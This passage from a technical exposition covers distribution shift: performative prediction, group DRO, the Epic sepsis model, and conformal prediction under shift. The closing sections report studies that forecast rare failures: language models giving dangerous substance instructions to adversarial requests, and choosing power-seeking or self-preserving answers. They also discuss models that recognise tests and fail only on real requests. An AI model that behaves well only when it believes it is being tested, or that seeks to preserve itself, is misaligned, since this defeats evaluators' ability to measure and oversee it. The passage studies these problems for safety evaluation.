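Robust methods usually start from a neighbourhood of past data, on the assumption that the decision itself doesn't move the target distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) studied the opposite case in *Performative Prediction*. Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution that results when someone publishes or acts on a forecast $\theta$. The loss that matters is

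$$\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}[\ell(Z,\theta)],$$

in which $\theta$ affects both the outcomes $Z$ and the loss $\ell$.

Suppose a drive takes 40 minutes on average when nobody publishes a forecast. Once an app forecasts $\theta$ minutes, some drivers choose another road, and the average falls to $40-0.5\theta$. If the app forecasts 40, which matches the past average, the new average is 20. If the app replaces its forecast with the latest average each time, it publishes 40, 20, 30, 25 and so on, and settles at 26.7. That forecast is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best forecast for the data it produces.

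Perdomo and colleagues proved that such retraining converges if the distribution responds weakly enough to the forecast. They measure the response as the Wasserstein distance $\mathcal D$ moves per unit change in $\theta$. For a squared-error forecast of a mean, the response must be below 1, and here it is 0.5. If it were 1.5, a forecast of 20 would be followed by forecasts of 10, 25, 2.5 and 36, and the swings would keep growing.

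A stable forecast need not have the lowest loss. If higher forecasts also made journey times less variable, with variance $100-2\theta$, the forecast with the lowest loss would be 27.1, because slightly overstating the journey time would make it more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable forecast and the lowest-loss forecast are close when the data respond only weakly to the forecast.

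Enlarging the neighbourhood around the old data doesn't solve the app's problem. If the neighbourhood contains all distributions with the original spread and a mean within $r$ minutes of 40, the minimax forecast under squared error is 40 for every $r$, because 40 is the middle of the range. Publishing that forecast still leads to an average of 20. The neighbourhood has to change with the forecast. For example, it could be centred on an estimate of $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for each $\theta$.

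To estimate that response, the app must deliberately vary its forecasts. If it published 20 on some days and 30 on other comparable days, the resulting averages would be 30 and 25, giving a slope of −0.5. That slope could not be estimated from records without forecasts, even years of them.

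## Classifiers used on groups and in hospitals unlike the training data

A *classifier* assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. One example is a program that detects tumours on tissue slides. Its predictions don't change the tissue, whereas a published travel time changes the traffic it predicts. But developers train the program on slides from a few hospitals and then offer it to other hospitals, where the patients, scanners and doctors' habits may differ.

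Let $x$ be the input, such as a patient's record, and $y$ the category, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or no sepsis. We can split their joint distribution in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Under *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. A new hospital might treat older patients, but patients with the same record have the same risk at both hospitals. Under *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ does not, so sepsis becomes more or less common but looks the same in the records. The relation $P(y\mid x)$ can also change for other reasons. If one hospital orders antibiotics for every fever and another only for suspected sepsis, an antibiotic order is weak evidence of sepsis in the first and strong evidence in the second.

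Label shift also changes how likely an alert is to be correct, but we can calculate the change. Suppose an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If the share of patients with sepsis falls from 7% to 2%, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 31% to 11%.

### Reweighting the training data

When only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can correct for it without a single diagnosis from the new hospital. *Importance weighting*, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000, multiplies the loss on each training example by

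$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell].$$

Suppose 80% of the patients in the training hospital are under 65, but only 30% in the new one are. Younger patients then get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and older ones a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. These weights can change which of two models we choose.

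| | Error, under 65 | Error, 65 and over | Ordinary average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 20% | 8.0% | 15.5% |
| Model B | 10% | 12% | 10.4% | 11.4% |

Large weights make the estimate noisier. By the usual approximation, an estimate from 1,000 records with these weights is about as precise as one from 390 unweighted records. If only 1% of the training patients were 65 or over, it would be about as precise as one from 20 unweighted records.

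The method fails for kinds of patient that the training data do not include. Suppose a tenth of the new hospital's patients are children and the training hospital had none. The children's weight would be 0.1 divided by zero. If model B's error on the adults is 11.4%, its overall error could be anywhere from 10.3%, if it is right about every child, to 20.3%, if it is wrong about every child. A KL ball around the training data has the same limitation.

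### Waterbirds on land

A classifier can do badly on rare kinds of cases even when the training data include them. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The group sizes below, apart from the 56, follow from those percentages and the total of 4,795 images.

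| Group | Training images | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |

A rule that uses only the background is therefore right 95% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network whose accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group, waterbirds on land. The average hardly reflects this failure because that group makes up only 1.2% of the data, so getting 40% of it wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

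*Group DRO* minimises the expected loss in the worst group instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;x,y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$. The neighbourhood consists of all mixtures of the four groups. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group.

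The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group at random, and a training image from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that image and $\eta$ a small constant, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the image, by a step proportional to the group's weight.

If $\eta=0.01$ and the loss stays at 1.1 in one group and 0.1 in the others, then after 100 draws from each group the first group's weight is 2.7 times that of any other. After 500 draws from each, it is about 150 times. For convex losses, the excess worst-group loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the only evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

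In those experiments, group DRO helped much more when combined with strong regularisation. To keep the network from fitting the training images perfectly, Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large parameters 10,000 times more heavily than usual or stopped training after one pass through the data.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
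|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

After standard training, the network classifies every training image correctly and the loss is close to zero in all four groups, so minimising the largest group loss is no different from minimising the average. In a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. Regularisation leaves some training errors, and the objective then determines which groups they fall in. Ordinary training concentrates them in the smallest group, where they add least to the average loss, so regularisation without group DRO made accuracy in the worst group far lower.

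Models also overfit small groups more. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant. The added term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,500 landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

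Importance weighting, with each group weighted in inverse proportion to its size, came close to group DRO on the birds, with 88.0% accuracy in the worst group compared with 91.4% for group DRO after tuning. But in a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, it reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training. For convex losses, some set of weights always gives the group DRO solution, but finding them means solving the group DRO problem. Such weights may not exist when the loss is non-convex.

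Someone has to know which groups matter and label every training image accordingly. Imperfect labels can still help. In the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the relevant attribute, gender, with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% with the right groups to 78.9%, but ordinary training reached only 37.8%. They also tuned the bird classifiers on a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. A developer with only the skewed data would find tuning harder.

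### Tumours in a new hospital

Group DRO's neighbourhood includes a marsh where half the waterbirds stand on land, because the data from such a marsh are a mixture of the four groups. But data from a hospital absent from the training set are not a mixture of data from the hospitals in it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets with realistic shifts. One contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the classifier has to tell whether the centre of each image contains tumour. Half the images do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

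Ordinary training on three hospitals gave an accuracy of 93.2% on new images from the same hospitals and 70.3% on images from another hospital. Group DRO, with the hospitals as groups, reached 68.4% in the new hospital. Two methods that favour image features with similar statistical behaviour in every training hospital reached 64.2% and 59.5%. Accuracy varied by six to eight percentage points between repeated runs of the same method, so the ranking is uncertain, but none of the three special methods brought accuracy in the new hospital close to 93.2%. Group DRO did raise worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0% on a data set of online comments, where the worst group was a minority already present in the training data.

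The gap of 23 points may overstate the effect of the shift, because the new hospital's slides could be harder to classify. The images come from only ten slides per hospital, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). One can rule out a difference in difficulty by adding some data from the new place to the training set and testing there again. Koh and colleagues did this for images of wheat, and accuracy in the new fields rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, but they did not do it for the tumour slides. They chose their ten data sets because accuracy dropped, and left out others in which it did not. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can seriously reduce accuracy, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

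*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a standard set of tests for methods meant to work in new places. With a modern network and artificially varied training images, ordinary training performed as well as the best specialized methods. The paper recommends that every method specify how to choose its settings. A researcher who tunes them on data from the new place uses information that a developer would not normally have. *ERM++* (2023) reports that more careful tuning put ordinary training ahead of all recent methods on DomainBed.

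Ordinary progress was hard to beat partly because accuracy after a shift tends to rise with accuracy before it. *Accuracy on the Line* found a close relation of this kind across many models and several tasks, including classifying satellite and wildlife images. To see how it could arise, suppose a classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(s)$, where $s$ measures how well it separates the categories, and a shift halves $s$ for every classifier. An accuracy of 90% then falls to 74%, and one of 99% falls to 88%. All the classifiers lie on one straight line when $s$ after the shift is plotted against $s$ before it.

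The relation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for the tumour slides. It also does not hold when classifiers rely on different features. With the strong penalty, one bird classifier had an average accuracy of 95.7% but only 21.3% in its worst group, while the other had 96.6% on average and 84.6% in its worst group.

All these scores date from 2019 to 2023, and developers now usually start from models pretrained on far larger collections. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images in 2021, was much more accurate on altered versions of a standard photo collection than other models with the same score on the original. The tuning in *ERM++* also worked on a larger pretrained network, where it beat ordinary training by 15%. But pretraining makes the tests harder to interpret, because outsiders often cannot check whether a supposedly new place was in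 the pretraining data.

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes models trained on tumour slides from two of the hospitals. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses the slides to study whether a classifier's stated probabilities remain accurate. The 70.3% is a baseline from 2020, not an estimate of how a current model would do in a new hospital.

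### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. Epic built its first sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019.

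The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC in Michigan was 0.63, whereas Epic's documentation listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

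At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model flagged 843 and missed 1,709, or 67%. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* also reports that if clinicians responded to every high score, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

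Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that Michigan's threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms, but it would miss more than 67% of the cases and would not change the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Local tuning could have raised the AUC. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also reports the researchers' concern about the opacity of a proprietary model. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic answered that administrators can see the full formula and the inputs on their own systems.

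Epic also pointed to benefits for patients. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) describes a study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, in which alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. These results are compatible with a low AUC elsewhere, since an alert can speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects an infection.

### Shift or a different definition?

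The 95% confidence interval for Michigan's AUC was 0.62 to 0.64, so chance does not explain the result. A different rate of sepsis alone does not explain it either. The AUC compares patients with sepsis to patients without it, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged.

The definition of sepsis could explain much of the difference. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria such as organ dysfunction. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of onset and timing.

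Version 1 of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose half the patients with sepsis already have such an order, which puts their scores above those of 95% of patients without sepsis, while the other half score above only 60%. The AUC is then 0.78 if all the sepsis cases count and 0.60 if only those without an order do, even though the model, hospital and patients are the same. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model's scores could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment.

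Isolating the effect of shift requires comparing hospitals under a single definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) did this at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences between hospitals can therefore be about as large as the difference between Epic's best figure and Michigan's. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. The 2021 figures do not show how much of Michigan's shortfall came from shift and how much from the different definition. Finding out would require applying both definitions to both sets of patients.

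*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of version 1. Differences between hospitals may not explain all of that spread, because the AUC also depends on whether a study counts each patient once or each score separately. In the 2026 evaluation, the newer model's AUC at Michigan was 0.82 when calculated by hospital stay, but 0.75 when calculated by individual score for sepsis within the next four hours.

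### The second version

According to AI Incident Database's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022. The company adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that this definition did not exist when Epic developed version 1. A hospital can also adjust the new model to its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 still used version 1.

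The 2026 evaluation covered 227,091 hospital encounters, and all four health systems had adjusted the model beforehand. To compare them, Wong and colleagues set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
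| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and on every measure, but its scores still do not mean the same thing everywhere. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even though both sites had adjusted the model to their own records.

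The share of correct alerts partly reflects label shift. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common as at Oregon and the model had otherwise performed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Label shift does not explain the differences in AUC. Wong and colleagues suggest that these arise because the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when admitted than those that develop in hospital, and because it is less accurate in specialist centres with more complex patients.

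The evaluation left out some difficult cases. Following Epic's advice, it ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The alerts may also have affected the outcomes they predicted, as the published travel times did. Sepsis-3 counts a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt both. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

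### Choosing a radius before the model is used

Epic could have estimated a rough radius from its three original health systems by fitting the model on two, testing it on the third, and repeating this with each system left out in turn. With only three results, a fourth system drawn at random from the same population has a one-in-four chance of doing worse than all of them. With 19 results, the chance for the next system falls to one in 20. The AUCs in Epic's documentation spanned 0.07, and Michigan's was 0.13 below the lowest of them, so even a generous allowance based on that range would have been too small. By the time hundreds of hospitals were using the model, there were enough sites for a much better estimate, provided they all defined sepsis in the same way.

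A total variation or Wasserstein ball around the records would have been hard to use because two hospitals' records differ in countless ways that have nothing to do with sepsis. It makes more sense to limit the neighbourhood to changes in the mix of patients, as group DRO does. Suppose the model catches 70% of the cases that begin in the emergency department and 40% of those that begin later. Across the four systems in the 2026 evaluation, the later cases made up between 28% and 61% of the total. Over that range, the model would catch between 52% and 62% of all cases. Hospitals could report their share of later cases before installing the model. But a radius based on the mix of patients does not cover a change in what a record means, such as one caused by a new antibiotic policy.

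A hospital can also record the model's scores without showing them to anyone and compare them with what happens to the patients. If the model catches about 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital needs about 370 cases to estimate that share to within five percentage points. At the rates in the 2026 evaluation, Michigan would collect that many in about five weeks. The estimate would apply only to patients like those treated in those weeks. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the health news site STAT, in which the predictive value of Epic's algorithm fell significantly over time. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the test regularly.

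## Guaranteeing coverage and rare failure rates after a shift

If a new hospital and 19 earlier ones are all equally likely to have the worst results, the new one has a one-in-20 chance of doing worse than all the others, however the results are distributed. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses the same argument to put a range around any model's forecasts.

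Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days each patient will stay, and wants ranges that contain the actual stay 90% of the time. In the simplest version, it proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the model on one group of past patients and then leave it unchanged.
2. Apply it to other past patients, the *calibration* group, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort these $n$ errors and find the one with rank $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up.
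4. Add that error to each new forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the range.

Suppose ten calibration errors, in days, are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.5, 2.1, 2.8 and 4.0. The required rank is $0.9\times11=9.9$, which rounds up to 10, so the limit is 4.0 days. A patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets a range of 2 to 10 days.

The guarantee requires the old and new patients to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 11 ranks, so it exceeds all ten calibration errors with probability 1/11. The range contains the actual stay with probability 10/11, or about 91%. A poor model gives wide ranges, but the guarantee still holds. For 95% coverage, the hospital would need at least 19 calibration errors, because with only ten the range would be infinite.

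The 91% is an average over all the calibration groups of ten that the hospital might have had. About one in nine of these groups gives a limit that covers less than 80% of future patients. With 1,000 calibration errors, coverage nearly always lies between 88% and 92%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. If a fifth of them have surgery, ranges that contain the true value for every other patient but only half of the surgical patients still have 90% coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, cite proofs that a method that guarantees coverage for each possible input separately, under every distribution, must produce ranges with infinite average length.

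### What a shift costs

If the new patient comes from a distribution within total variation distance 0.05 of the old one, the probability that the range contains the actual stay can fall by at most 0.05, so a 90% range keeps at least 85% coverage. A hospital that expects such a shift can use a 95% range to guarantee at least 90% coverage.

The loss of coverage after a shift can be bounded using the distance between the distributions of the errors, which can be much smaller than the distance between the distributions of the patients' records. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes the same about its own, more general bound. Kolmogorov distance is enough for this purpose because coverage depends only on whether an error falls below a limit. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which a total variation bound guarantees no coverage,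 while a Kolmogorov bound still leads to a range with 90% coverage in large samples.

A hospital can measure the distance between error distributions only after it knows how long the new patients stayed, and by then it could recalibrate instead. Without those outcomes, it has to assume something about the shift.

### Reweighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of patients changes. They give each calibration error its patient's importance weight $w(x)$ and assign the new patient's weight to an added infinite error. The limit is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total.

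The earlier weights were 0.375 for patients under 65 and 3.5 for older ones. If the errors of 2.1 and 4.0 days belong to the two older patients among the ten, the total weight for a new patient under 65 is $8\times0.375+2\times3.5+0.375=10.375$. Errors up to 2.8 days account for 63% of this weight and errors up to 4.0 days for 96%, so the limit is still 4.0 days. For a new older patient, the infinite error has 3.5 of the total weight of 13.5, or 26%, so the range is infinite. It becomes finite with about 32 calibration errors in the same proportions of younger and older patients.

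Tibshirani and colleagues predicted the noise made by aircraft wing sections from five measurements, using 1,503 records and 5,000 random splits of the data. They created the shift by resampling the test records to favour certain values of two of the measurements.

| Test data | Method | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shift | ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shift | weighted, true weights | 90.8% |
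| Shift | weighted, estimated weights | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell shifted inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier assigns probability $\hat p$ to an input being shifted, that input's weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Training the classifier requires many inputs from the new place but no outcomes. One of their two classifiers had exactly the right form for the artificial shift, but the other, more flexible one did equally well on average. The flexible classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99. As *KMM-CP* (2026) also states, the guarantee requires the calibration data to include every kind of input that can occur in use.

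### Ranges for a whole neighbourhood

A hospital that does not know what will change can ask for coverage under every distribution in a neighbourhood. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this for balls defined by a $\phi$-divergence, such as KL or chi-squared. If the calibration data are exchangeable, the resulting ranges have almost exactly the required coverage for every distribution in the ball.

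For a chi-squared ball of radius $r$, the calculation is short. Let $\beta$ be the coverage before the shift and $q$ the coverage after it. The opponent does most harm by scaling the probability of all covered cases down by one factor and that of all other cases up by another. The divergence is then $(q-\beta)^2/(\beta(1-\beta))$, so the lowest possible coverage is

$$q=\beta-\sqrt{r\,\beta(1-\beta)} .$$

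At $r=0.05$, the coverage of a 90% range may drop to 83.3%. To keep 90% coverage, the hospital has to calibrate for 94.9%. Like a KL ball, this ball excludes any kind of case that was impossible before.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, remove that restriction with two allowances, as in a Lévy neighbourhood. Every error may change by up to $\delta$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the errors may take any value. The worst-case limit is the ordinary limit for coverage $0.9+\varepsilon$, plus $\delta$. With 1,000 calibration errors, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta$ equal to half a day, the hospital would take the 951st smallest error instead of the 901st and add half a day. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.10 or more, no finite range guarantees 90% coverage.

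Aolaritei and colleagues tested both approaches on image classifiers, where the range becomes a set of every category to which the classifier assigns a high enough probability. They added noise to test images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and replaced between 1% and 5% of the labels with wrong ones. Ordinary conformal sets lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the two-allowance method and the chi-squared method of Cauchois and colleagues both kept at least 90%. The two methods' sets were similar in size for the objects, but the chi-squared sets were much larger for the digits. The chi-squared method had an advantage because Aolaritei and colleagues tuned its radius separately for each amount of noise. For their own method they derived $\varepsilon$ from the share of wrong labels, but the theoretical value of $\delta$ was too loose, so they used a smaller one that worked.

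Aolaritei and colleagues also used a real shift, photographs of wild animals from cameras in new locations. The smallest prediction sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 possible categories. They needed the correct labels from the new cameras to find the right pair of allowances, and they leave estimating the allowances in advance to future work. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same two adjustments to safe planning.

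### Wrong records among the calibration data

Suppose the new patients are like the old ones, but someone typed 40 instead of 4.0 in the list of ten errors. Every range then extends 40 days either way, so it covers nearly everyone but is too wide to be useful.

Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, studied calibration data under Huber contamination. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the cumulative distributions of the clean and the false errors. In large samples the limit $q$ solves $(1-\varepsilon)F_1(q)+\varepsilon F_2(q)=0.9$, so the coverage of clean cases is

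$$F_1(q)=\frac{0.9-\varepsilon F_2(q)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With 5% contamination, coverage lies between 89.5%, if all the false errors are tiny, and 94.7%, if they are all huge. This contamination of the calibration data lowers coverage by at most half a percentage point, whereas a shift of the same size in total variation can lower it by five. The greater danger is that the range becomes too wide, and once 10% of the errors are false and huge, its width has no upper limit.

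Clarkson and colleagues tested this on photographs that paid workers had labelled with one of ten categories. With clean labels, the sets had 90% coverage and contained 1.5 categories on average. With 40% of the labels wrong, coverage of the correct label rose to 99% and the average set grew to 5.5 categories. Their corrected method reduced coverage to 91.7% and the average set to 2.2 categories. The method requires the rate at which workers mistake each category for each of the others, which the experimenters could work out because they also had clean labels.

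### One failure in 10,000 tests

If the coverage of a 90% range drops to 85%, misses rise by half, from 10% to 15%. For rare events, the same kind of bound allows a far larger relative increase. Suppose a developer tests an AI system on 10,000 requests and it does something dangerous once. One failure is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but to leave that uncertainty aside, suppose the true rate on test requests is exactly $p=0.0001$.

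If requests in real use are within total variation distance 0.001 of the test requests, the failure rate in use can be as high as

$$0.0001+0.001=0.0011,$$

or 11 in 10,000. This happens if one real request in 1,000 is of a new kind and the system fails on all of them.

In a KL ball of radius $r$, the highest rate $q$ solves

$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=r .$$

At $r=0.01$, $q$ is 0.0038, or about 38 in 10,000. The next table applies both radii to more common and rarer events.

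| Rate in tests | Highest rate in use, total variation 0.001 | Highest rate in use, KL 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 38 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,001 in a million | 1,570 in a million |

Both neighbourhoods are small enough to be useful for a prediction range or an average loss, but they give only a loose bound on the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tests. To guarantee that such a failure becomes at most twice as common, the developer would need a total variation radius of 0.0001 or a KL radius of about 0.00004.

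A better assumption is a limit on how much more common any kind of request can become. If no kind becomes more than twice as common, no failure rate can more than double, however rare the failure. But this assumption also rules out kinds of request that were absent from the tests, and those may be what the developer is most worried about.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Even without a shift, tests can miss rare failures because real use involves far more requests than testing. A failure that occurs once in a million requests on average has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but is almost certain to appear in ten million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred.

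A language model's answers vary when someone repeats the same request. Each request therefore has its own probability $p$ of producing the unwanted behaviour, and this can be measurable even if a single try would almost certainly be harmless. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ exceeds, which roughly predicts the riskiest of $n$ requests. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for large $n$

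$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c},$$

with positive constants $C$ and $c$. Jones and colleagues estimated the constants from the ten riskiest test requests and extrapolated.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast is then $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

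Their main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests meant to extract the instructions. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested four Claude models on 100 to 1,000 of these requests, then forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests.

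Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make it choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does in longer tasks.

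All these forecasts assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and even a small difference can greatly change the risk of the riskiest request. If the two distributions differ by 0.001 in total variation, up to 90 of 90,000 real requests may be of a kind that the tests lacked, and a single one could exceed the highest risk forecast. Attackers also adapt to the model they face, so releasing it changes the requests it receives.

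### When a model can recognise a test

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that language models sometimes recognise tests, for instance from an artificial scenario or an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. Some models' reasoning has included statements that they were probably being tested. Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the failure rate in tests can differ greatly from the rate in use.

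Suppose a model never fails when it treats a request as a test and fails once in 1,000 requests otherwise. Suppose also that it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. The failure rates are

$$0.10\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\ \text{in tests,}\qquad 0.95\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{9.5}{10{,}000}\ \text{in use.}$$

More tests of the same kind would only confirm the lower figure. The total variation distance between test requests and real ones is at least $0.90-0.05=0.85$, so a bound based on it is useless, as it was for the triggered inputs of a poisoned model. The shift also affects the cases the developer cares about, because the model fails only on requests that it classifies as real.

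If the developer knew which tests the model had recognised, they could discard those and count one failure in the remaining 1,000. That would give an estimate of the true rate, though from a tenth of the data. The model's written reasoning gives some indication of which tests it recognised, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

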